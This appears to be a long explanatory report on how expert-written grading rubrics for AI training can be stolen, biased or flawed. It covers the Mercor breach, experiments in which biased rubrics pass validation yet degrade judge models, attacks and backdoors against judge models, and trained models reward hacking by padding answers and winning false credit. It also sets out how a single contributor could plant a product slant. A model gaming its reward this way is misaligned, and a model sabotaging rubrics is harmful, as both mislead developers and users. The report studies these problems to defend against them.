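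Mercor has not said whether anyone checked its rubrics for changes, and no published source reports tampering or rules it out. The company's public statement and letter both deal with what the intruder took. Mandiant may well have looked for alterations, and Mercor says it gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so laboratories may know more than the public does.

Tampering is unlikely, given what is known about the thieves. Lapsus$ makes money by threatening to publish stolen data, and it would earn nothing by secretly changing a rubric. But TeamPCP has said it wants to share its victims with other gangs, so Lapsus$ may not be the only group that had Mercor's credentials. Kannegieter suggests that more sophisticated hackers could also have got in, but calls this speculation.

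Older rubrics are fairly simple to check. A vendor can compare every stored rubric with a backup from before 24 March, and a laboratory can compare the vendor's copy with the one it received. Neither comparison works for rubrics written during the week of the break-in, because they have no earlier version. For those, the vendor would need an edit log that the intruder couldn't alter, or would have to ask the experts who wrote them to reread their work.

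Mercor now audits its outside software, changes its passwords and keys regularly, and has its systems monitored around the clock. These measures make another intrusion of either kind harder, but Mercor can't use them to check whether a rubric written in March still matches what its author intended.

A stranger could change Scale's editable Google Docs without stolen credentials, so in one way they were a clearer integrity problem than anything established about the Mercor breach.

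### Are vendors a weak point in national competition?

Kannegieter, a Yale law student who used to work at an AI start-up, argues that the breach matters to competition between the United States and China. American laboratories stay ahead in professional work partly by paying for expert data that isn't on the web. If vendors can't protect that data, a competitor can get it without paying the experts. The stolen Mercor files were allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than the company was paying its contractors each day. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to be interested, and points to Anthropic's allegation that three of them copied its models' abilities by training on the models' answers. He wants the American government to help vendors with security, as the NSA already does for defence contractors, and thinks controls on chip exports matter more if data is easy to steal.

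The comparison of prices works only if the files contain a good share of the finished data, and Kannegieter concedes that no outsider knows whether they do. Lapsus$ and the plaintiffs' lawyers say that most of the stolen material is video, identity documents and source code. In June, after Kannegieter's essay appeared, Mercor described the effect on customers as very limited, though it has an interest in saying so. The price of the stolen files is also only an asking price, and nobody has reported a buyer. Even with a complete set of rubrics, a rival would still need a judge and a great deal of computing power.

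These objections weaken the example more than the general argument. Mercor works for several leading laboratories, so one break-in could expose secrets from all of them, and a stolen password gave an intruder access for days. Laboratories that use their own platforms have reduced this risk for the rubrics.

Contributors remain just as exposed, because their files stay with the vendor that hired them. Kannegieter leaves their personal data out of his argument to concentrate on competition, but it is the only valuable thing Mercor has confirmed losing. A foreign intelligence service looking to recruit insiders on American AI projects could use a list of experts, with their faces and home addresses, long after the rubrics they wrote were out of date.

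## An experiment with biased rubrics that passed validation

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a rubric to make it biased. The biased rubric passed the usual test and still made a model worse. Nobody has reported an intruder or a recruited insider changing a laboratory's rubric.

Developers usually test the judge by comparing its decisions with people's on a benchmark. If the two agree often enough, developers use the judge on new questions, for which they have no human decisions. Ding and colleagues asked what a hostile editor could do with a rubric that nobody checks on those new questions.

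### What the editor could change

The judge in this experiment read a question and two answers and had to name the better answer, with no ties allowed. Its rubric gave the same general instructions for every question, rather than a list of weighted criteria. For helpfulness, the researchers started from the instructions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test. For harmlessness, they started from a human-written rubric based on published safety definitions.

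The editor could rewrite the rubric but couldn't change the judge's parameters, the questions or the answers. For both the validation set (the benchmark) and the target set (the new questions), the editor had 2,000 comparisons with recorded preferences and could see how the judge decided them under a draft rubric. The researchers held back another 1,000 comparisons from each set for the final measurement.

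Ding and colleagues call the effect rubric-induced preference drift. Let $A(R)$ be the share of comparisons on which a judge using rubric $R$ agrees with the recorded preference. An edited rubric $R'$ causes drift if it meets two conditions:

$$A_{\text{target}}(R')<A_{\text{target}}(R)-\tau$$

$$A_{\text{validation}}(R')\ge A_{\text{validation}}(R)-\epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest drop on the target set that counts as drift, and $\epsilon$ is the small loss that a checker would tolerate on the validation set.

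The main judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Both helpfulness settings used the UltraFeedback dataset for validation. Their targets were real-world questions and creative writing requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The two harmlessness settings used three collections of safety comparisons. In one setting, the researchers validated on PKU-SafeRLHF and targeted RMB. In the other, they validated on Anthropic's data and targeted PKU-SafeRLHF.

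### How far the judge drifted

| Target | Validation, original rubric | Validation, biased rubric | Target, original rubric | Target, biased rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 0.728 | 0.732 | 0.619 | 0.524 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 0.728 | 0.721 | 0.591 | 0.545 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.826 | 0.547 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.627 |

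With the first biased rubric, the judge's agreement with people rose by 0.4 percentage points in validation, so someone checking the rubric would have had no reason to reject it. On real-world questions, agreement fell by 9.5 points to 52.4%, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. In the RMB setting, the validation score rose by two points while agreement on the target fell by 27.9.

That last figure is far from typical, though it is the one quoted most. The researchers tried three other pairs of datasets, where the falls were 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points. The median fall across all seven pairs is 4.6 points. The smallest fall came from swapping the datasets in the worst setting, so that RMB was used for validation and PKU-SafeRLHF was the target. How much damage an editor can do without failing validation seems to depend heavily on what the validation set covers.

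Some drift also occurs unintentionally. When Ding and colleagues tuned rubrics only to raise the validation score, agreement on the PKU-SafeRLHF target fell from 0.698 to 0.651, about two thirds of the fall that the biased rubric caused. On RMB it rose to 0.850. So the very large drop on RMB took deliberate steering, but an honest editor who trusted the benchmark too much could have produced much of the smaller drop on PKU-SafeRLHF. A drift of a few points is therefore poor evidence that a suspicious rubric was written maliciously. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a version of the study listed at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, presents the problem in its abstract as a failure of ordinary rubric editing and doesn't mention attacks.

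Changing the judge didn't remove the bias. When two other models, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, used the rubric from the RMB setting, their agreement on the target fell from 0.822 to 0.605 and from 0.731 to 0.543, respectively. The researchers then repeated the work with a smaller Gemma model as the first judge. They describe the harmlessness results of this repeat as weaker and more mixed, but they were measuring the gap between validation and target scores, which can shrink when a high target score falls towards a lower validation score. Agreement on the target fell in all twelve combinations of setting and judge, by between 1.1 and 21 points.

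### From the judge to the trained model

A judge with odd preferences does lasting harm only if a model learns from it. To test whether a model would, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of answers from each dataset, once with the original rubric and once with the biased one. They used the labels in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answer labelled better in each pair. DPO is simpler than the GRPO training that laboratories use with expert rubrics, because it doesn't calculate a reward or have the model write new answers during training.

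The trained models were small, at about two billion and eight billion parameters. For harmlessness, the researchers chose "uncensored" versions so that existing safety training wouldn't affect the result. Each trained model then answered 1,000 new prompts four times. A separate reward model picked the best of the four answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two models' best answers.

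If the biased labels had made no difference, each model would have won about half of the comparisons. The larger model trained on biased labels won 40.2% on real-world questions and 41.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and was often no better than before training. DeepSeek-V3, which judged the comparisons, was not fully independent because it had also rewritten the rubrics, but the separate reward models also gave win rates of around 40%.

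These results come from the settings where the judge had drifted by 9.5 and 7.1 points. Ding and colleagues didn't train a model in the RMB setting, so the experiment doesn't show what a fall of 27.9 points would do.

The damage also extended to the kind of question the benchmark covered. A model trained only on validation-type questions with biased labels won 43.1% of comparisons on such questions for helpfulness and 33.7% for harmlessness. When training mixed both kinds of question, the harmlessness win rate fell to 23.9%, the lowest in the study. The judge had still agreed with people on the validation set as often as before.

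The biased rubrics could pass validation because an agreement score measures how often a judge makes mistakes, but not whether those mistakes favour one kind of answer. Suppose two judges each make 270 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so both score 0.73. If the first judge's mistakes are scattered in all directions, many of them will cancel out in training. But if the second judge's mistakes all favour the same kind of answer, a model can learn to write that kind of answer.

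In the published examples, the learned habits look more irritating than dangerous. One model gave a one-word answer where a short explanation would have been better, and another refused harmless requests. But over-refusal can't be the only problem with the harmlessness models, because a reward model that scored only harmfulness also gave better scores to answers from models trained with the original rubric.

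A later survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that by the time anyone notices such contamination the damage "may already be permanent". This claim goes further than the experiment. Replacing the rubric won't repair a model that has already learned from it, but a laboratory that has kept an earlier copy of the model and the unlabelled answers can label the answers with the new rubric and retrain from that copy. This takes money and time, and someone must first find out which rubric was at fault.

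### Readers preferred the biased versions

To rule out the possibility that the edited rubrics were simply confusing, Ding and colleagues also showed people and two language models the original and an edited rubric side by side, without saying which was which, and asked which was better. Each comparison had 30 evaluations. The language models consistently preferred the biased rubrics, and people tended to as well.

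The sample of 30 evaluations is small, and one rubric would have to win at least 21 of them to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the two models was DeepSeek-V3, which may have rated its own writing more highly. The original helpfulness rubric was a single plain paragraph, while the edited ones were longer and more organised, so readers may have preferred them for their polish. Comparing a biased rewrite with an equally polished honest one would have been a better test of whether people can tell them apart.

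*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judge models, concludes that the biased rubrics are effectively invisible to standard human review. The survey was written before the study included its human comparison. Even with that comparison, the claim is too strong, because the readers only had to pick the better rubric. They weren't asked to look for bias, told which questions the judge would grade, or shown its decisions.

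Still, the result counts against relying on reading alone to review rubrics. A reader can spot a wrong dose in the text, but in this experiment each instruction could look sensible, and the harm came from how the judge weighed the instructions when two answers differed. Even a careful reader looking for that problem would find little sign of it in the rubric's text.

Other studies found that judges are sensitive to the numbering and wording of their instructions even without an attacker. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renumbered the levels of a rating scale but kept each level's definition. A judge that followed the definitions would have reached the same verdicts. In 30 configurations of judge and task, agreement fell by more than the study's threshold for ordinary noise, and no judge was fully immune. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks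 to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points across twelve wordings of the prompt for the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) sets out two kinds of check that a reviewer could run for this problem. If an editor rewords a safety rubric without changing its meaning, the verdicts should stay the same, and if the editor makes it more lenient, they should mostly shift from unsafe to safe. According to the survey that warned of permanent damage, safety judges broadly fail both kinds of check. A reviewer who understands a rubric correctly may therefore still be wrong about how a judge will apply it.

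### The defences tried

Ding and colleagues tested three common precautions on the Qwen3-14B judge. The table shows how far the judge's agreement on the target still fell, in percentage points, compared with the original rubric.

| Target | No defence | Worked examples | Three judges voting | Second validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
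| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Worked examples helped the least. The researchers gave the judge the biased rubric and two or four sample decisions of the intended kind, none of them from the target set. The column shows the better of the two results. On creative writing, even that result was slightly worse than using no examples.

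A majority vote among Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 helped noticeably only on real-world questions. Voting cancels mistakes that judges make independently, but all three used the same biased rubric. Giving each judge a rubric by a different author might work better, though the study doesn't test that.

The last defence required a rubric to do well on a second benchmark as well as the first. This cut the loss by roughly a third to a half in three settings. It had no effect in the RMB setting, because the most damaging rubric passed both tests, and its score on the second benchmark rose from 0.869 to 0.892. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the selected rubric raised that score from 0.800 to 0.919 while agreement on the target fell from 0.731 to 0.541. A developer looking only at the benchmarks would have thought this a clear improvement. The researchers chose again among their existing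 biased rubrics and didn't write new ones to pass the second benchmark, so an editor who knew about both benchmarks might do more harm than the table suggests.

The obvious remedy is to collect human decisions on the target questions, and detecting a large drift wouldn't take many. By a rough calculation, if the original rubric's score is already known, about 20 comparisons would usually reveal the fall on RMB, about 200 the fall on real-world questions, and about 900 the fall on creative writing. But ratings by doctors or lawyers are expensive, and a laboratory would have to pay for more each time it added a new kind of question.

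An easier check, which needs no human decisions in advance, is for a reviewer to run the old and new rubrics on the same target questions and read the cases where the judge's decision changed. In the RMB setting, at least 279 decisions in 1,000 must have changed, so the reviewer would have had many cases to read. Ding and colleagues recommend auditing individual cases, along with wider testing and sensitivity analysis, but they didn't measure how well this works. The check also requires an older version that somebody trusts. A shared rubric usually has one, but a prompt-specific rubric doesn't, because a contributor writes it from scratch.

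### Other attacks on judges

Editing the rubric is an unusual way to mislead a judge. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies on the security of judge models in detail, and most of the attacks they describe work through the answers the judge reads. Some answers contain hidden instructions, while others use phrases or formatting that judges tend to overrate. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, a study listed at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, stylistic edits that kept an answer's meaning raised its score by one to two points on a nine-point scale and succeeded more than 65% of the time.

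An attacker can also corrupt the judge's training data. In one experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, altering 1% of this data tripled the score of the attacker's model. The altered data planted a backdoor, which made the judge overrate answers containing a particular cue. The attacker also controlled the model being evaluated and could make it supply the cue. Contributors normally can't do that, but they do produce training data for judges, as Surge's annotators did for Meta.

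### How far this carries over to a contractor

The editor in Ding's experiment most resembles someone on a laboratory's training staff who maintains a shared rubric. A vendor's project manager, whose instructions go to hundreds of contributors, may have similar reach, and so may the members of a small expert panel like Vanguard's.

An ordinary contributor is in a much weaker position. One rubric determined every label in the experiment, whereas the average expert on Scale's PRBench wrote only about half a percent of the criteria. If a laboratory trained on a set like that, the other criteria would come from people who didn't share the contributor's aim.

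The contributor also has less information than the editor, who could check the judge's decisions on thousands of labelled comparisons to see whether a draft had the desired effect. There is no published evidence that contributors routinely get such feedback, so they would have to guess whether their changes worked.

The contributor's job is easier in one respect. The editor had to shift a judge's overall impression through general instructions, while a contributor writing a prompt-specific rubric can add a criterion and set its weight. This changes the reward more directly, but it is also easier for a reviewer to see because the rubric states the weight as a number.

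Ding's models learned from preference labels, but Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested something closer to how laboratories use rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The bonus was large, since they counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5.

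The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the worst case, its HealthBench score ended at 36.1, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. In the other two settings, Wang and colleagues think the rewarded feature was too rare in the model's own answers for training to reinforce it. So reinforcement learning can also teach a model a biased standard, at least a small model, when the bias is strong and applies to every prompt. The bias that one contractor could introduce through a handful of rubrics doesn't meet either condition.

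Of Ding's findings, the readers' preference for the biased versions applies most directly to expert-written rubrics. Laboratories don't usually test each prompt-specific rubric against a benchmark, so the main safeguard is a reviewer who reads it. A contributor's biased rubric may be less effective than Ding's, but a similar kind of reader would review it.

Ding and colleagues also gave their editor the fairly easy goal of making the judge disagree with people more often, and any disagreement counted. A contributor working for a drug company would need the model to favour one product and otherwise behave normally, because a general decline in quality would draw attention. The experiment doesn't show whether a biased rubric can achieve something that specific.

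## What ordinary rubric flaws do in training, and which repairs have been tested

An honest author can leave something out of a rubric and do damage similar to that done by the editor in Ding's experiment, who set out to make a judge worse. A doctor writing a rubric for the heartburn question may list everything a good answer contains but not think to penalise padding or false claims, because no colleague would hand in five pages of half-true material. A person marking answers by her rubric would notice the padding and take off points anyway. In training, only the criteria count, and hundreds of updates strengthen whatever raises the score, including habits the author never considered. One omission in one rubric matters little, but authors tend to omit the same things, so the same bad habit can raise the score on thousands of prompts.

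### How false credit grows during training

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this effect in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each field they trained the model twice, changing only the judge. They compared both judges with a reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of decisions in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both.

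Every 25 steps, the researchers used the model's answers to 300 test prompts to identify the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected.

With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. By the end of the weak judge's medical run, the panel rejected about two thirds of what the model seemed to have just learned. The training reward kept rising, so a developer watching only that number would have seen steady progress.

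HealthBench scores support the panel's findings. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit under the weak judge, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with labels from medical and science experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct. The weak judge matched the experts less well, so panel error is less likely to explain its much higher figures.

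### Three errors that judges make

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 credits that the panel had rejected. The errors fall into three groups of similar size. The published descriptions leave out the subject matter, so the first and last examples here are invented.

- **Partial credit counted as full (36%).** A criterion requires an answer to name two warning signs and explain why each is urgent. The answer names both and explains neither, but the judge marks the criterion as met.
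- **Something unstated counted as stated (35%).** Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give a real case. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it the credit.
- **The right topic counted as the right claim (29%).** A criterion requires a warning that antacids can reduce the absorption of some antibiotics. The answer says that heartburn medicines may interact with other drugs, and the judge accepts this.

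The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors but still makes all three kinds. Vendors' rule that each criterion make a single point should help with the first kind, because an answer can't half meet a criterion with only one part.

Fan and Yoon also tested how much a judge's credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 answers from training that the judge had marked as meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything relevant to that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content behind, which would inflate both figures, but they are so high that this probably doesn't explain most cases.

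### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A judge can also apply a flawed rubric correctly. To separate rubric flaws from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when grading without them.

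Judging without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The make-up of the rubrics may be the reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check that claims are true or that something undesirable is absent. An author can list ten facts that belong in an answer within minutes, but can't list every false statement that might appear beside them. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind that it met fell from 51.6%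 to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more false claims, though Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and didn't test whether different rubrics would have prevented it.

The grading without rubrics wasn't neutral either, because its instructions favoured the original model's style. The panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but with vaguer instructions the panel might have preferred the original model less often.

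Physicians seem to write somewhat more balanced rubrics. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight goes to accuracy and to things an answer should avoid. When graded without a rubric, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions, compared with 1.02 on the other prompts. But the model had learned from machine-written rubrics, so this result doesn't show that training on the physicians' criteria would have gone better.

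### Later studies and a dispute about the cause

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a second group at Scale AI that shares one author with the first, reports the same pattern. The group trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. On the hard part of HealthBench, Claude's score for the model peaked at 31.2% at step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by 22 points from its peak.

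In both Scale studies, the model learned from machine-written rubrics. Fan and Yoon trained on HealthBench criteria written by physicians and got a similar result, in which the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. Expert authorship therefore doesn't prevent the problem, at least with the small judges Fan and Yoon used.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) confirms the reversal in medicine but disputes Mahmoud's explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the detailed criteria for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which test whether an answer makes the right decision for the person asking, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of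 the consensus criteria that applied, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one. To test this, the researchers kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a reward. When an answer had to meet all the criteria in a group to earn any credit for that group, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. When the judge gave one overall score for the whole list, as in the best variant of Gunjal and colleagues, it rose to 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

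This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria causes part of the harm. But even the best of these changes recovered less than 40% of the loss, so Mahmoud's explanation could account for much of the rest. In science, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points.

The reversal is also less certain outside medicine. When two judges from different companies compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and the other preferred it in 1%. For writing, both strongly preferred the trained model.

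### What the repairs gained

Researchers have tried or proposed several repairs for these flaws. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria and adding conditions that void a group. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rubric on bad answers before training. Fan and Yoon make the judge look for evidence and revise the rubric as training proceeds.

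| Repair and model size | Test | Usual rubric training | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropping, 8 billion parameters | HealthBench-Hard, late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Random dropping, 8 billion | ResearchQA (science), late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Grouped criteria, 4 billion | Physicians' consensus criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Testing on bad answers, 3 billion | AlpacaEval (general requests), win rate adjusted for length | 18.2 | 24.3 |
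| Evidence checks and revision, 4 billion | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy only | 10.6 | 13.0 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the repairs because the models and tests differ too much. All of the experiments dealt with accidental flaws, and none tested whether a repair would remove a deliberately planted biased criterion, so what follows about deliberate bias is inference.

### Dropping criteria at random

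In Rubric Dropout, the training program ignores a random portion of each rubric at every step, and ignoring 30% to 50% works best. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer to a prompt, so the comparison between answers stays fair. A superficial habit, such as opening every answer with a summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation, no longer reliably earns a reward. Without dropout, the science model's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the length limit.

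The method needs no extra calls to the judge, but it mostly slows the decline. The best medical score at any point in training was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. A laboratory that stopped a run without dropout at its peak would score higher than the 30.1 in the table, if it could afford a strong judge to find that peak.

The results also vary between runs. The largest medical gain was three points, from a four-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it. A second run with the same kind of dropout scored 23.1, which is no improvement. The gain in science was larger, at seven points, but it comes from a single run.

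The heartburn rubric with the added product line shows how dropout might affect a planted criterion. When all six criteria apply, Answer B, which names the product, always beats Answer A. If the program drops three of the six at random, B wins 50% of the time, A wins 30%, and they tie 20%. The product line would have less influence on training, but training would still favor B overall.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

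In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an urgent medical case, the stages might be ruling out an emergency, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way answered the message about the feverish baby in half the space and met both of the physicians' criteria.

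The score of 36.8 in the table is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so extra material can earn points. However, the untrained model's cautious answers meet fewer of the detailed criteria, so it isn't better in every respect.

Grouping also works against the purpose of single-point criteria, because a judge that gives one verdict on several requirements is more likely to give full credit when only some are met.

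Grouping could also give a planted criterion more weight. If the product criterion sat in a group with three sound ones, an answer that omitted the product would lose the credit for all four. The model that writes the group descriptions might remove or soften an odd criterion, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Testing a rubric on bad answers

RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for gaps in a rubric before a model can find them in training. One agent, a language model with a set task, writes an answer that meets every criterion but does the job badly. A second confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves the new criteria. In one example, an answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in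 Asia. It gets full marks under the original rubric, but the revised rubric also checks the location.

Accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 77.1% with rubrics revised in this way, compared with 70.1% for rubrics straight from the model and 74.0% for the best competing method. It fell to 71.7% when the agent only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

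In training, RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On one measure, Qwen3-4B scored 42.4 with it and 42.2 with the next-best method. The researchers say their evidence that it reduces reward hacking is indirect, and they used only machine-written rubrics. A vendor could adapt the idea for experts by showing a doctor a bad answer that her rubric rates as perfect and asking her to revise the rubric.

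This method would probably miss the product line, because it searches for bad answers that score well, whereas the product line also marks down good answers. To find such a line, a vendor would need to search for good answers that lose points.

### Grading without the rubric

Grading without a rubric revealed the reversal in Mahmoud's study, but the researchers used it only to measure the problem and did not test whether it improved training. A laboratory could use it to decide when to stop training, but strong judges are expensive. In the dropout study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

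Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tried a stopping signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely the same model was to write them given only the prompt. If training is working, those answers should become more likely even without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In three medical runs with the weak judge, the saved copy of the model chosen by this signal scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score. Copies chosen by the training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it, so the signal gave a small improvement.

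The signal would not help against a planted criterion, because it treats whatever the rubric rewards as the target. A judge that never sees the rubric avoids this problem, but it might still find nothing wrong with a single answer that recommends a well-known brand, and the preference would show only across many answers.

### Requiring evidence and revising criteria

Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The answer gets the lowest of the three scores as credit. Removing these checks lowered accuracy on HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points, about half of the gain in the table, though they ran each setting only once.

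Between stages of training, another model rewords unclear criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". By the end, the system had revised 45.2% of the physicians' HealthBench criteria at least once. Each revision must preserve the original meaning, which protects a doctor's intention but would also protect a saboteur's. Clearer wording might also make a planted criterion more effective.

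### Telling malice from error

Neither a rubric's text nor the model trained on it reveals the author's motive. If a medical rubric has no criterion against unnecessary scans, the model learns the same thing whether the author was in a hurry or was paid by a company that sells scanners to leave the criterion out.

It's hard to establish that a particular flaw caused a particular habit. Wang and colleagues could do so because they had added a known bias and tracked its bonus separately from the ordinary score. Even then, the step at which the model began to exploit the bias ranged from 68 to 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the favoured feature already appeared often in good answers. In training on following instructions, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at about step 116 and a preference for self-praise at about step 478. A laboratory investigating a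 real model has no separate score for a bias it doesn't know about, and several biases may affect the model at once.

The type of bad habit a model learns is some evidence of whether its rubric was sabotaged. Padding appears in many studies with no attacker, so it is no reason to suspect anyone. Consistently favouring one company's drug would be stranger, but doctors can also favour a brand without meaning to deceive anyone. Ordinary flaws are so common that most odd behaviour in a trained model probably has an innocent cause. This makes sabotage harder to detect, and a vendor that accused contributors based only on a model's behaviour would mostly accuse honest people.

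Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as payments, messages, or the same slant across many rubrics by one author. Automatic revision makes that slant harder to see unless the vendor keeps the original wording and every later version.

A laboratory can correct a flawed rubric and retrain the model without knowing why the flaw was there, but the reason determines how much else it needs to check. Correcting similar omissions may be enough if the flaw was an honest mistake, but if the author introduced it deliberately, someone has to reread everything that person wrote or reviewed.

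## How much one contributor could plant

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical model on 12,519 prompts, each with its own rubric. Language models wrote those rubrics, but suppose that experts had written them, and that one doctor had written 40. She would control about 0.3% of the set:

$$\frac{40}{12{,}519}\approx 0.32\%$$

Suppose that 200 of the prompts concern heart-rhythm disorders, including all 40 of hers. Her share of that specialty is 40/200, or 20%.

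The doctor's numbers are illustrative, because vendors don't publish how many rubrics each contributor writes for an order. At the ten hours per rubric that writers described to The Verge, forty rubrics would take her ten full-time weeks, and some projects close within days. But a 0.3% share isn't unreasonably high, since it is slightly less than the average expert's share of Scale's PRBench.

Which percentage matters depends on what she wants to change. All 12,519 prompts shape the model's general manner of answering. Its answer to someone with an irregular heartbeat probably depends much more on the 200 similar prompts, although training on other subjects can also affect it.

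### Why honest rubrics may not push back

Other people's rubrics stop a slant only if they give the model a reason to avoid it. Let $s$ be the doctor's share of the rubrics. Suppose each of hers pushes the model towards some habit, such as naming a certain product, with average strength $a$, and each honest rubric pushes against the habit with average strength $c$. The habit grows as long as

$$s\,a>(1-s)\,c$$

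If the model treats heart-rhythm questions as a separate subject, her position is far better than her 0.3% share of the whole set suggests. With a 20% share of the heart-rhythm rubrics, she succeeds unless each honest rubric counteracts her aim at least a quarter as strongly as each of hers promotes it. Across the whole set, 1/312 as strongly would be enough to stop her.

The rubrics from honest contributors might do little to counter a planted slant. None of the five original criteria in the heartburn example concerns products, so an answer that names one gets the same reward as an equally good answer that doesn't. Criteria against irrelevant material and the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model would reduce the slant somewhat. A laboratory could also add a standing criterion against unrequested brand names, as He and colleagues did against self-praise, but someone would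 have to think of the slant first.

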